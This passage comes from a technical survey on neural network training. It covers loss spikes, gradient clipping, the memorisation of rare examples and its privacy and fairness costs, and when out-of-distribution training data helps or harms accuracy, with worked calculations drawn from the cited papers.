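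The loss function mattered too. Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident of the recorded label. The displaced images had correct labels, so they soon lost their influence, and only the mislabelled ones still benefited from the edge of stability. Kwag and colleagues made the displaced images artificially, without keeping pixel values in the valid range, so they are OOD by origin. Among the natural images, distance from the class centre was loosely correlated with alignment to the steepest direction at the edge of stability (0.39, up from −0.11 earlier in training).

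The data are also only part of the explanation for the steepening. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. The training images were the same throughout, but the largest curvature fell at low learning rates and ended above its starting value only at higher ones. This shows that having images with opposing signals in the dataset isn't enough to cause the steepening. Opposing signals could still be a cause, because the runs with low learning rates also made less progress in the 200,000 steps allowed.

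### Loss spikes in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. During training the loss sometimes spikes, and it doesn't always recover. Engineers have often responded as if the latest data were to blame. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the team training PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, saw roughly 20 spikes. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of text that had triggered it. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same batches caused no spike when the PaLM team replayed them from different checkpoints.

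Repetitive text can make training spikes more likely. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two spikes at the start of training to data with very little variety, such as a single token repeated across the model's whole context. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) found that batches with spikes often contained long runs of a repeated phrase. Leaving those runs out of the loss removed many of the gradient spikes, though not all. However, the same run could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one, or with the data in one order but not after a reshuffle. Such filters can also stop a model from learning anything from a document. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used OLMo's filter in an experiment on planted documents, and two documents that appeared only once received no gradient.

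Chen and colleagues tested whether individual examples were responsible for the spikes. They trained a model with 162 million parameters at a high learning rate to provoke spikes. During a spike, a small number of tokens had losses above 100. Masking as little as 0.2% of tokens, which excludes them from the loss, removed the visible spikes. In their usual batch of 262,144 tokens, that is about 520 tokens, which would add 0.2 to the average loss if each had a loss of 100. Masking also made the training loss consistently worse over the whole run. One plausible reason is that masking high-loss tokens also discards difficult text the model would have learned from.

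Skipping whole batches worked less well. Chen and colleagues dropped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, and returned the optimiser to its state one or two steps earlier, but new spikes soon followed. If a few bad batches had been the underlying problem, skipping them should have stopped the spikes.

They also examined the worst prediction at the peak of one spike. The text ended with "Command", and the correct next token was "ery", to complete "Commandery", but the model was extremely confident that it was "ible". The loss was 610, whereas a model that gave equal probability to all 50,260 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of only 10.8. Replacing "Command" with a comma, while keeping "ery" as the target, cut the loss to 12.7. The passage came from held-out validation text, so the model had not just trained on it. It is unusual but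 legitimate English that happened to reveal that the model was in a fragile state.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the underlying instability lies in the model's parameters and optimiser state, and that particular tokens trigger it. Their best evidence comes from five pairs of runs. The runs in each pair had the same settings and random seed, except that only one had adjustable multipliers in its normalisation layers, which keep activations at a steady scale. All five runs without the multipliers had spikes, while the five with them trained smoothly. They acknowledge that spikes provoked by high learning rates in small models may differ from those in large ones.

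A loss spike can occur without any unusual example. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with two parameters and a fixed loss. With a learning rate of 0.95, the parameters start in a steep part of a valley, where the loss rises tenfold within two steps. They then bounce to a gentler part and settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the threshold of 2.11.

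### Evidence from a large training run

The published training records of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open language models, allow a comparison at much larger scale. A spike is counted when the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. Two of the models, with 3.7 billion and 36 billion parameters, saw the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate. The smaller had 226 spikes, including those on stretches of training that the team later discarded, and the larger had 33. The data can't explain this difference, but the models differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison doesn't identify what made the larger one steadier.

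A loss spike in the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, shows how data and model state interact. The loss rose about twentyfold around step 199,555, from roughly 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from a checkpoint at step 199,500, and the spike came back in nearly the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five had a spike within the next few steps. When the team went back further, to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without trouble. If the replays used the same batches, those batches harmed one version of the model but not another that had taken a slightly different path. Trouble returned about a thousand steps later, and the team restarted more than forty times from one checkpoint before going back to an earlier one got the run past it.

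The learning rate also seems to matter. In *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier model from the same developers, the learning rate fell over the course of training, and the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The smallest K2-Horizon model also had a falling rate, and 91% of its spikes came that early. In the runs that kept the rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% did. The developers suspect that the constant rate caused the later spikes. This would fit the threshold of 2/η, since training can stay stable at higher curvature when the learning rate is lower.

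Many spikes do little lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026), a model of biological sequences and text, recovered from its spikes without intervention, and its loss on held-out data was about the same before and after. The K2-V2 team rolled back training only for wide spikes, which had sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes skipping the update at a spike and randomly returning the same data to later batches. This fits the evidence about the model's state better than discarding the data does, because the model can still learn from a valid example when it is in a different state.

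### Gradient clipping

A common precaution is to limit how far any one batch can move the model. Gradient clipping replaces the gradient g with

g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is a chosen maximum, often 1. A gradient of length 0.5 passes unchanged, while one of length 50 keeps its direction and shrinks to length 1. In plain gradient descent, no batch can then move the parameters by more than ηC in one step.

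Gradient clipping limits the influence of a whole batch, and only indirectly that of a single example. Suppose the ordinary examples in a batch contribute a gradient of length 0.5, and one strange example contributes a gradient of length 50 at right angles to it. After the combined gradient is clipped to length 1, the strange example still supplies nearly all of the step, and the ordinary part has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01. Limiting the strange example separately would require clipping each example's gradient before averaging, or using a robust loss that grows more slowly for large errors.

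Clipping doesn't prevent loss spikes either. Chen and colleagues' runs had spikes despite a limit of 1 on the gradient's length. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the same limit took effect on only 1.5% of steps in the first phase of training and 0.5% in the second. The gradient's length gave no useful warning until the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun. A small gradient can also start an oscillation if the curvature is above the threshold, and clipping then limits the size of the swings but doesn't reduce the curvature.

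Most language models are trained with a version of Adam, an optimiser that limits the effect of sudden large gradients. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. With the settings in Chen and colleagues' runs, a sudden, enormous gradient would move a parameter by only about 0.45 times the learning rate in that step, whereas a steady gradient moves it by the full learning rate. A single extreme gradient is therefore unlikely to move the model's parameters far by itself. But the averages depend on past batches and can be out of date. *COPUS* attributes some of its spikes to increases in batch size and learning rate, after which the average of squares took a few steps to adjust.

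Limits can also apply to each parameter separately. Rosenfeld and Risteski modified plain gradient descent so that any parameter whose gradient exceeded a threshold took a step of fixed size. They also gave less weight to the latest gradient. The modified method matched Adam on CIFAR-10, with only about 10% to 25% of parameters above the threshold at each step. In *ROOT*, He, Han and colleagues (2025) split the running sum of gradients into a base part and an "outlier" part, and discard the outlier part. By their formulas, the part they keep is the original sum with every entry cut off at a fixed maximum, although they present the method as a smoother alternative to hard clipping.

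He and colleagues treat the discarded part as noise from anomalous samples, but the cut-off also reduces the influence of rare, valid examples with large gradients.

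## How much do models gain from rare examples of their own distribution?

Reducing the influence of rare examples does no harm if a model learns nothing useful from them. For the post office, we can calculate an upper limit on how much they improve accuracy. Each of the 368 valid lone digits represents a subpopulation with a frequency of 1/50,000. If a network trained without them got every future digit of those kinds wrong, and one trained with them got every one right, the 368 digits would add 368/50,000, or about 0.74 percentage points, to accuracy. The real gain would be smaller, because a network guessing among ten digits is sometimes right. The possible gain is larger for datasets with longer tails.

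### Why a lone example can be worth fitting

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed in flight, and assumes that all members of a subpopulation have the same label. The learner doesn't know how common any particular subpopulation is. In the hardest version of the problem, a model can't infer one subpopulation's label from another's, so it can only guess the label until it has seen an example from that subpopulation.

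Suppose a subpopulation has appeared exactly once among n training examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, the expected frequency of this one is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman proves that each lone example a model gets wrong adds τ₁ to its expected error on future cases. In his Zipf example of 50,000 subpopulations, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. That is less than half the frequency of the post office's rare digits, but there are 8,500 lone examples, compared with 368 in the post office case. A model that guessed among ten classes on all 8,500 would lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy, in a setting where even the best possible algorithm has an error of 15%.

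Fitting every lone example can be the best policy even if most of them are useless. In another of his examples, half of the target distribution consists of subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n each, and the other half of far rarer ones with a frequency of 1/n² each. A training set of n = 50,000 examples would have about 9,200 lone examples from the more frequent subpopulations and 25,000 from the far rarer ones. The subpopulations of the 9,200 make up 18% of future cases, while those of the 25,000 make up only 0.001%. An algorithm that knew the frequencies could ignore the 25,000 with almost no loss of accuracy. But each of the 34,200 is the only example from its subpopulation, so a learner that doesn't know the frequencies has to fit them all to be sure of fitting the useful ones.

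In this simple version, a model can change its answer for one subpopulation without affecting any other, so memorising a useless example does no harm. In some other models, fitting one example changes the predictions for others, as when fitting the point (20,0) moved the whole line.

Fitting a rare example helps less when its label may be wrong. Ignoring a lone example raises expected error by τ₁ multiplied by the difference between the probability that its recorded label is correct and the probability of the next most likely label. If those are 80% and 10%, the increase is 0.7τ₁. An ordinary 7 labelled 1 is probably mislabelled, and memorising that label can do harm. In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) also find that the value of memorising depends on noise, in linear models with more parameters than examples. Depending on how the noise compares with certain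 thresholds, the best predictor must either fit the training data almost exactly or leave a training error close to the noise level.

The theory also holds only if a good part of the target consists of subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If every rare subpopulation had a frequency of 1/(2n²) or less, ignoring all the lone examples would add at most 1/n to the error, however many there were. What a model learns from one example must also carry over to the rest of that example's subpopulation. Feldman proves this for some linear classifiers with very many input features, but only argues that it is likely for neural networks.

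### Measuring memorisation and influence

To test the theory on real networks, Feldman and Zhang used two scores. The memorisation score of training example i is

mem(i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S) − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S without i)

where S is the training set, h is the trained model, and the probabilities cover the randomness of training. An image that networks get right 95% of the time after training on it, and 15% of the time otherwise, has a score of 0.8. The influence score is the same difference measured on a test example j:

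infl(i, j) = P(h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, trained on S) − P(h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, trained on S without i)

Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70% of the training set, because leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. They recorded which training and test images each network classified correctly. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For every training image, they then compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. With 2,000 networks, about 1,400 are trained on a given image and 600 aren't, which keeps the standard error of each score below about 0.025.

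Estimating memorisation scores from random subsets changes what they mean. Suppose a network gets a rare pattern right exactly when it has trained on an example of it, and two images in the full training set show that pattern. Leaving out only one of them would make no difference, because the network would still learn the pattern from the other, so each image's memorisation score should be 0. But the other image is missing from 30% of the random subsets, so the estimated score is 0.3. A moderate score therefore doesn't show that an image is the only one of its kind.

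A low score can be misleading too. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measured, on a different scale, how much training on a record improved a language model's predictions of that record. The figure was 0.495 for records with near-duplicates and 1.410 for unique ones. Yet records with near-duplicates can be easier to extract from the model. Their scores are lower because each copy accounts for only part of what the model has memorised.

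### What networks lose without the images they memorise

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had an estimated memorisation score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed all of these roughly 400,000 images, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy, so the network can do without them.

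The difference of 0.8 points is modest, but it may understate the value of rare, valid images, because some of the removed images were mislabelled and removing those may have helped the network. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, distinguishes memorised examples that strongly influence at least one test example from those that influence none, although both have high memorisation scores.

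Memorised images also seem to help models trained without labels. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) removed between 500 and 16,000 images from CIFAR-10 and trained image encoders on the rest without labels. Removing the most memorised images hurt performance on three later classification tasks more than removing random ones did.

If the long-tail theory is right, many memorised images should each help the model classify a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images with the same label, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence score of at least 0.15 on the test image.

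| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of test set | Test images influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. The post office would probably gain less from its rare digits than an organisation with more varied images would gain from its rare images.

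Feldman and Zhang then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%. That accounts for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost, so nearly all the benefit of these training images was limited to the test images they were paired with. However, Feldman and Zhang used the same test set to find the pairs and to measure the drop in accuracy. On a fresh test set, removing these images would probably reduce accuracy less, and other rare images would have matches instead.

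The theory has some support from outside image classification. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that Zheng and Jiang corroborated it on language tasks, but cautions that theoretical settings in which memorisation is necessary may not resemble typical datasets.

### Do near-duplicates explain the pairs?

An anonymous reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper objected that a truly rare training image would be very unlikely to have a match in the test set. The reviewer suspected that most of the matching pairs were near-duplicates split by chance between the training and test sets. If so, the theory would matter much less for datasets without such pairs.

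A long tail has so many rare subpopulations that some will appear in both the training and test sets, so matches between the two aren't suspicious in themselves. In the Zipf example, about 8% of test images would belong to a subpopulation with exactly one training example, which is close to the 7.7% of CIFAR-100 test images that were influenced by a single training image. The agreement is partly luck, since the choice of 50,000 subpopulations was arbitrary.

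But near-duplicates are common in CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a network to find the closest training image for each test image, and a person then inspected the closest pairs. They found 891 test images with a duplicate or a very similar image in the training set. One network, ResNet-110, had an error of 2.9% on these images and 26.1% on the whole test set. Replacing the duplicates with new images raised the error of six networks by an average of 2.73 points. The 891 images and 2.73 points are very close to Feldman and Zhang's 888 test images and 2.5 points.

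The two sets can't be the same, though. ResNet-110 misclassified only about 26 of the 891 duplicates, while Feldman and Zhang's networks, which were slightly more accurate overall, misclassified about 247 of their 888 images even when trained on the full training set. Unless the networks differ greatly on duplicates, at least about 220 of the 888 images are not in Barz and Denzler's set. The overlap could still be large.

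Feldman and Zhang acknowledge that pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the influences they found are below 0.4. In their reply to the reviewers, which the NeurIPS conference published with the paper, they add that many pairs between 0.15 and 0.3 don't look like either. They conclude that memorisation would still be important without the near-duplicates, though perhaps less so.

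A low influence score alone doesn't rule out a near-duplicate. If a network would get a test image right 70% of the time without an exact copy in the training set, adding one can't have an influence above 0.3. When Barz and Denzler replaced roughly a tenth of the test images, ResNet-110's overall error rose by 3.2 points, so its error on the replaced images rose by about 32 points. The average duplicate may therefore have an influence of only about 0.3. The argument for the weaker pairs depends on how the images look, and many of the paper's examples show different photographs of similar objects.

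For ImageNet, *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) counted 890 test images with near-duplicates in the training set. Even if all 890 were among the 1,462 test images in the pairs, that would leave 572 others. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found 831 training images that exactly duplicate test images, but each has a different label from its copy. These duplicates can't form pairs, because the images in a pair must share a label. Photographs of the same scene are harder to count, and a search for duplicates may miss them.

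The way people collect images can also distort how common a subpopulation appears. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that 34 of the 50 test images in ImageNet's planetarium class show the same building in Buenos Aires. Training on photographs of that building would therefore help a model far more on this test than in recognising planetariums in general.

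There is therefore good evidence that models benefit from memorising rare examples, but the size of the benefit on ordinary data is uncertain. Repeating the search for pairs with Barz and Denzler's cleaned test set would give a better estimate for CIFAR-100.

### Combining rare features

The limit of 0.74 points is based on the assumption that a rare example helps only with its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that models can also combine what they have memorised from different rare examples.

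Their theory uses a linear model, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the answer. Suppose many examples contain only common features, and from these the model learns that one feature is worth 2 and another 3. If an example with both of these and a rare feature A totals 9, A must be worth 4. If another example with the feature worth 2 and a rare feature B totals 7, B must be worth 5. The model can then predict 9 for A and B together, though it has never seen that combination. This works only if most examples contain at most one rare feature, since the model can't separate the values of two that always appear together. Noise in the original examples carries over into the predictions, and the error grows with the number of rare features combined.

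Zhou and colleagues then trained neural networks to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were MNIST digits, but the researchers also took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and gave each a value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared in only one training example. The test examples contained two of these characters, a combination that did not appear in training.

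Three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. Strong weight decay, which penalises large parameters and discourages memorisation, raised their training losses only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but raised their test losses to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth network, which mixed the three images together from its first layer, had a test loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay. Memorising the characters helped only the networks whose design let them reuse each character separately.

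The test examples reused the ten drawings the networks had trained on. The experiment therefore shows that networks can recombine memorised images, but not that they would recognise a new drawing of the same character. Strong weight decay may also have done more than prevent memorisation. If two independent features each have a frequency of 1/50,000, they appear together in only one case in 2.5 billion, so the ability to combine them would add almost nothing to accuracy on ordinary cases. This ability matters more when future cases contain rare features more often than the training set did, as in these experiments.

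Memorisation can also interfere with learning. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) argues that it harms generalisation when combined with spurious correlations, patterns that happen to fit most of the training data but aren't reliable. For example, a network could label images with a blue sky as planes, except for a few birds that it memorises. It would fit all its training data but fail on new birds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorising a rare feature with a spurious association or a wrong label can make combinations worse.

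### Who loses when models cannot memorise

Differential privacy is a guarantee that one person's data have little effect on a trained model. For any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set of possible outputs, it requires

P(output from S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from S′) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. This limits the memorisation score to at most e^ε − 1 + δ. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no score can exceed about 0.11, so the model can learn very little from a lone example. Compression, which makes a trained network smaller, for instance by deleting some of its parameters, can also limit memorisation, though without such a strict guarantee.

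Feldman calculates how limiting memorisation can affect groups differently. In one example, a training set has 50,000 examples from a large group and 10,000 from a small one. Each group has 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and there are ten classes. Capping the memorisation score at 0.5 raises the error by about 1.5 percentage points for the large group and 3.5 for the small one. The average increase, weighted by group size, is about 1.8 points, roughly half the small group's increase. The small group loses more because it has fewer examples of each subpopulation, so the model depends more on memorising single examples.

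Groups of equal size can also lose different amounts. If both had 50,000 examples, but one had 25,000 subpopulations and the other had 5,000, the more varied group would lose about 3.1 points under the cap and the other 1.5.

Experiments support this. Feldman cites work by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov in which private training reduced accuracy more for less well represented groups, and later work by Hooker and colleagues in which compression reduced accuracy unevenly. In both cases, error rose most on atypical examples. Carlini and colleagues found that the digits and photographs that private models got wrong, but ordinary models got right, were mostly atypical or outlying.

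Private training also lowers overall accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Feldman reports results from 2017 in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. This would fit the idea that more varied data require more memorisation. But private training usually clips each example's gradient and adds random noise, which can also make common patterns harder to learn, so the drop doesn't all come from rare examples. Better methods could recover some of the lost accuracy.

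Feldman suggests evening out the loss of accuracy across groups by using weaker regularisation, less compression or weaker privacy for the groups that lose most. Weaker privacy would give less protection to people in small groups, whose records may already be the easiest to single out.

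## When does training data from another distribution help, and when does it harm?

Training data from outside the target distribution can still be useful. Suppose the post office has labelled only 100 digits from its envelopes, and a bank offers thousands more from its cheques. The bank's digits are OOD, even if they look ordinary. They still show what a 7 looks like, so a model that uses them depends less on which 100 digits the post office happened to label. But the more of them it uses, the more closely it fits the digits on cheques instead of those on envelopes. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) showed that these two effects can make a model's error on the target distribution fall when a few OOD examples are added and rise when more are.

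### Two Gaussian classes

Their simplest case has two classes and one measurement, such as telling 1s from 7s by width alone. In the target distribution, the widths in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred at −μ for 1s and μ for 7s. Suppose people write larger on cheques, so both centres are higher by δ in the bank's data. The classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, puts its threshold midway between the two class averages. The best threshold for the target is 0.

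Now pool n target examples with m OOD ones, half from each class. Each class average rests on (n + m)/2 examples and has a variance of 2/(n + m). The midpoint of two independent averages has half that variance, 1/(n + m). The OOD examples also pull the midpoint towards δ in proportion to their share of the data, so its expected position is δm/(n + m). The mean squared distance from the best threshold is the variance plus the squared bias:

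1/(n + m) + (δm/(n + m))²

Moving the threshold slightly away from 0 raises the error only a little, because the extra mistakes in one class nearly balance the mistakes avoided in the other. For small shifts, the increase over the minimum error is therefore proportional to the square of the threshold's distance from 0, with constant ½μφ(μ), where φ is the standard normal density.

De Silva and colleagues plot a case with 100 target examples, μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.16 (which they state as a mean of 5, a shift of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 10). The classes overlap so much that even the best threshold has an error of 30.85%.

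| OOD examples | Variance (thousandths) | Squared bias (thousandths) | Sum | Error above the minimum (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.088 |
| 24 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.079 |
| 64 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 0.088 |
| 200 | 3.3 | 11.4 | 14.7 | 0.129 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 0.225 |

If s = m/(n + m) is the OOD share of the data, the sum becomes (1 − s)/n + δ²s². It is lowest at s = 1/(2nδ²), and the OOD data no longer helps once its share reaches twice that value. In this example, the two shares are 19.5% and 39%, or about 24 and 64 OOD examples.

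De Silva and colleagues give the best number as 28. The variance in their appendix, 1/(n + m), is correct for a standard deviation of 1, and their error formula also has its minimum near 24 once the mean and the shift are divided by 10, so the variance doesn't explain the difference. The difference hardly matters, because the errors at 24 and 28 are only about 0.0001 percentage points apart.

The outcome depends on how δ² compares with 1/n:

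- If δ² is below 1/(2n), every additional OOD example lowers the error.
- If δ² is between 1/(2n) and 1/n, the error falls and then rises, but it never gets back to where it started.
- If δ² is above 1/n, enough OOD examples make the model worse than having none.

With 100 target examples, the boundaries are at shifts of 0.07 and 0.10 standard deviations. Pooling helps as long as δ² < 1/n + 1/m. Once δ is much above 1, this condition fails even for m = 1, so no amount of data from the other distribution helps.

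More target data makes OOD data less useful. With 1,000 target examples and the same shift, the best number of OOD examples is still about 20, but they reduce the excess error by 1% instead of 10%. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) similarly finds that, for a simple classifier with many inputs, the more target data there is, the more similar another task must be before its data help.

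A large target set also reduces the effect of a few OOD examples. If the post office had 50,000 digits of its own, 250 OOD digits shifted by one standard deviation would raise the error by only about 0.0002 percentage points, but the same 250 shifted by 100 standard deviations would raise it by about 2 points.

The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. If the bank's 1s were narrower than the post office's and its 7s wider by the same amount, the midpoint would stay at 0, so the bank's digits would add no bias and would help in any quantity.

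Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derived a similar rise and fall for linear regression in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, although De Silva and colleagues later wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted or demonstrated this pattern. Suppose there are p input features, n target examples and label noise with variance σ², and let D² be the expected squared distance between the two sources' true coefficients. When the inputs have the same distribution in both sources, adding the other source's data never harms if D² is at most σ²p/(n − p), and always harms if D² is at least σ²n/(n − p). Between these boundaries, it helps up to a certain amount of data. With one feature, many examples and σ² = 1, the boundaries are almost the same as those for δ² in the Gaussian case, 1/n and 1 + 1/n.

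### Image experiments

The gain in the Gaussian example is under 0.01 percentage points, so the example proves that the effect is possible but not that it matters. De Silva and colleagues also looked for the effect in image classifiers, usually with about 100 target images. They trained a network to tell birds from cats, using rotated birds and cats as the OOD data. With small rotations, adding more OOD images kept lowering the error on upright ones. With larger rotations, the error fell and then rose as more were added. In a small network, the error was higher with 5,000 images rotated by 135° than with none. Blur had the same pattern in a frog-and-horse task, where lightly blurred images always helped and heavily blurred ones helped only in small numbers.

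In another test, the OOD images showed different objects. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks and added images from one task to another. For instance, they added ships and trucks to birds and cats under the same two labels, so a ship could be labeled as a bird. For some pairs of tasks, the error also fell and then rose. Ships may help with birds because the network learns edges and textures from them that are useful for any photograph, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

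They found the pattern in three collections used to study shifts between domains. One was MNIST digits rotated by various angles. Another was PACS, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. There, the pattern appeared when the target data was photographs and the OOD data was sketches of dogs, elephants and horses. The third was DomainNet, a similar collection, where two of the three OOD styles produced the pattern in a task with 40 kinds of animal. The network in that task had only five target images per class and got 85% of test images wrong, compared with the 97.5% expected from random guessing.

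The result was different on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet images of the same ten classes. Adding ImageNet images kept lowering the error on CIFAR-10, though more slowly than adding CIFAR-10 images did. Under the Gaussian formula, this can happen when the shift is small. Alternatively, the error may have started to rise if the experiment had continued with more ImageNet images.

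Common remedies didn't prevent the harm. With birds and cats as the target and ships and trucks as the OOD data, De Silva and colleagues tried random crops and flips, and also pre-training on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats. Both lowered the error overall, but it still rose as the OOD share grew. It also rose when they tuned the training settings on a validation set of only target images, which requires knowing which images are OOD.

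As in the formula, the dip became shallower or disappeared with more target images. The experiments are therefore good evidence about small target sets but weaker evidence about the large ones most image classifiers train on.

### Weighting OOD examples when their source is known

If the post office knows which digits came from the bank, it doesn't have to choose between pooling them and throwing them away. It can minimise a weighted objective,

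α × (average loss on target examples) + (1 − α) × (average loss on OOD examples)

where α is between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian case, the best choice gives each OOD example 1/(1 + mδ²) of the weight of a target example. With 200 OOD examples and δ = 0.16, that is about a sixth. The squared distance is then 7.5 thousandths, compared with 14.7 for pooling and 10 for using no OOD examples. An unlimited supply would bring it down to 7.2. Pooling an unlimited supply would raise it to 25.6.

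Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) prove in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* that, when estimating a normal mean in any number of dimensions, using both sources with the best weight always beats using the target alone, however far away the other source is. They relate this to Stein's paradox, the discovery that pulling an estimate of several averages towards an arbitrary point by the right amount reduces the expected error. The gain can be very small, though. In one dimension, with 100 target examples and a shift of two standard deviations, it is at most 0.25%.

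Choosing the weight requires some knowledge of the shift. In three or more dimensions, one can estimate a good enough weight for this problem from the data themselves. For other models, Jain and colleagues choose it with held-out target data. They tested the approach on film reviews from IMDB, with Rotten Tomatoes as the other source. The weighted objective consistently beat training on either source alone, whereas simple pooling could get worse as they added more Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

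The weighted objective also worked for De Silva and colleagues' networks. Setting α to 1/2 gives the two averages equal weight, so when there are twenty OOD images for every target image, each OOD image counts a twentieth as much as a target image. This weighting kept the error falling on PACS, but on pairs of CIFAR-10 tasks it did so only when combined with random crops and flips. A value of α found by search did better in both cases. Filling at least half of each training batch with target images also helped, because a random batch might contain almost none.

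They report that the best α rose as they added OOD images and came close to 1 without reaching it, and they conclude that OOD images always bring some benefit. But the design of their search almost guaranteed these results, because they left out α = 1, which would ignore the OOD images, and for each larger set they tried only values at or above the previous best. The Gaussian calculation does imply that OOD data always bring some benefit, but not that the best α rises. In the example with 100 target examples and δ = 0.16, the best α falls from about 0.87 with 24 OOD examples to 0.75 with 200, and their search would have missed such a fall.

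This approach depends on knowing the source of every example, and a down-weighting method without that knowledge has to infer which examples to trust.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The best-known theory of learning from two sources is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. As De Silva and colleagues restate it, a classifier that minimises the weighted objective has, with probability at least 1 − η, a target error of at most

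e* + 4√(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) × √(2d log(2(n + m + 1)) + 2 log(8/η)) + 2(1 − α)(d_H/2 + λ)

Here e* is the lowest target error that any available rule achieves, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of rules is. The distance d_H reflects how much the rate at which two rules disagree can differ between the two sources. λ is the lowest sum of target error and OOD error that any single rule achieves.

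Pooling corresponds to α = n/(n + m), which turns the first square root into 1/√(n + m). As OOD examples are added, the second term shrinks and the third grows, so the bound contains the same two opposing effects as the Gaussian formula. But its values are far too large to be useful. An error rate can't exceed 1, yet at 95% confidence the bound for the example above is about 2.5 with no OOD examples and about 1.6 with an unlimited number. The actual error increases between those two cases, even though the bound decreases.

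One reason is λ, which measures the error of the best shared rule. The two classes overlap, so even that rule makes many mistakes, and λ is about 0.62. It would be just as high if the two sources were identical, so the bound penalises extra data that couldn't do any harm. De Silva and colleagues find that the bound's shape is closer to that of the true error when the shift is large.

This makes the bound a poor guide to how many OOD examples to use, although it is still valid as an upper limit. A simplified version implies that OOD data should get no weight beyond a certain number of target examples, but the exact Gaussian calculation never gives it zero weight.

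### Extra data with the same labelling rule

In the cases so far, OOD examples did harm by pulling the model towards a different answer. Under covariate shift, the same rule connects inputs to labels in both sources, so a sufficiently flexible model can fit both without conflict. Data from the other source can then be more useful than target data.

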